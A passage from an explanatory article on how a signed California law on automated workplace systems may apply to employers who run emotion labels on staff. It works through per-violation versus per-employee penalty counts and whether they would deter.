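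The law probably doesn't make an insurer wait for a reviewer before responding when someone is copying its client files. It excludes identity and access management tools from its definition of automated systems, and cutting off a login for an hour is arguably not discipline.

Barnes & Thornburg calls the $500 penalty modest but warns that it could add up quickly if the state counts violations per employee or per use. If Ines's company ran an emotion label on all 900 staff, it could owe $500 for a single violation or $450,000 for one violation per employee. Counting every screenshot would raise the penalty to $43.2 million for a single day. The signed text doesn't settle which method applies.

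The choice between a $500 penalty and a $450,000 one determines whether the law deters anyone. If labelling employees as anxious is worth $50,000 to a company, a $500 penalty wouldn't stop it even if discovery were certain. A $450,000 penalty would make the expected loss larger than the gain once the chance of discovery passed about 11%. The label is harder to discover than a camera in a bathroom, because employees have no simple way to find out that a model has labelled them anxious, and California doesn't generally require anyone to tell them.
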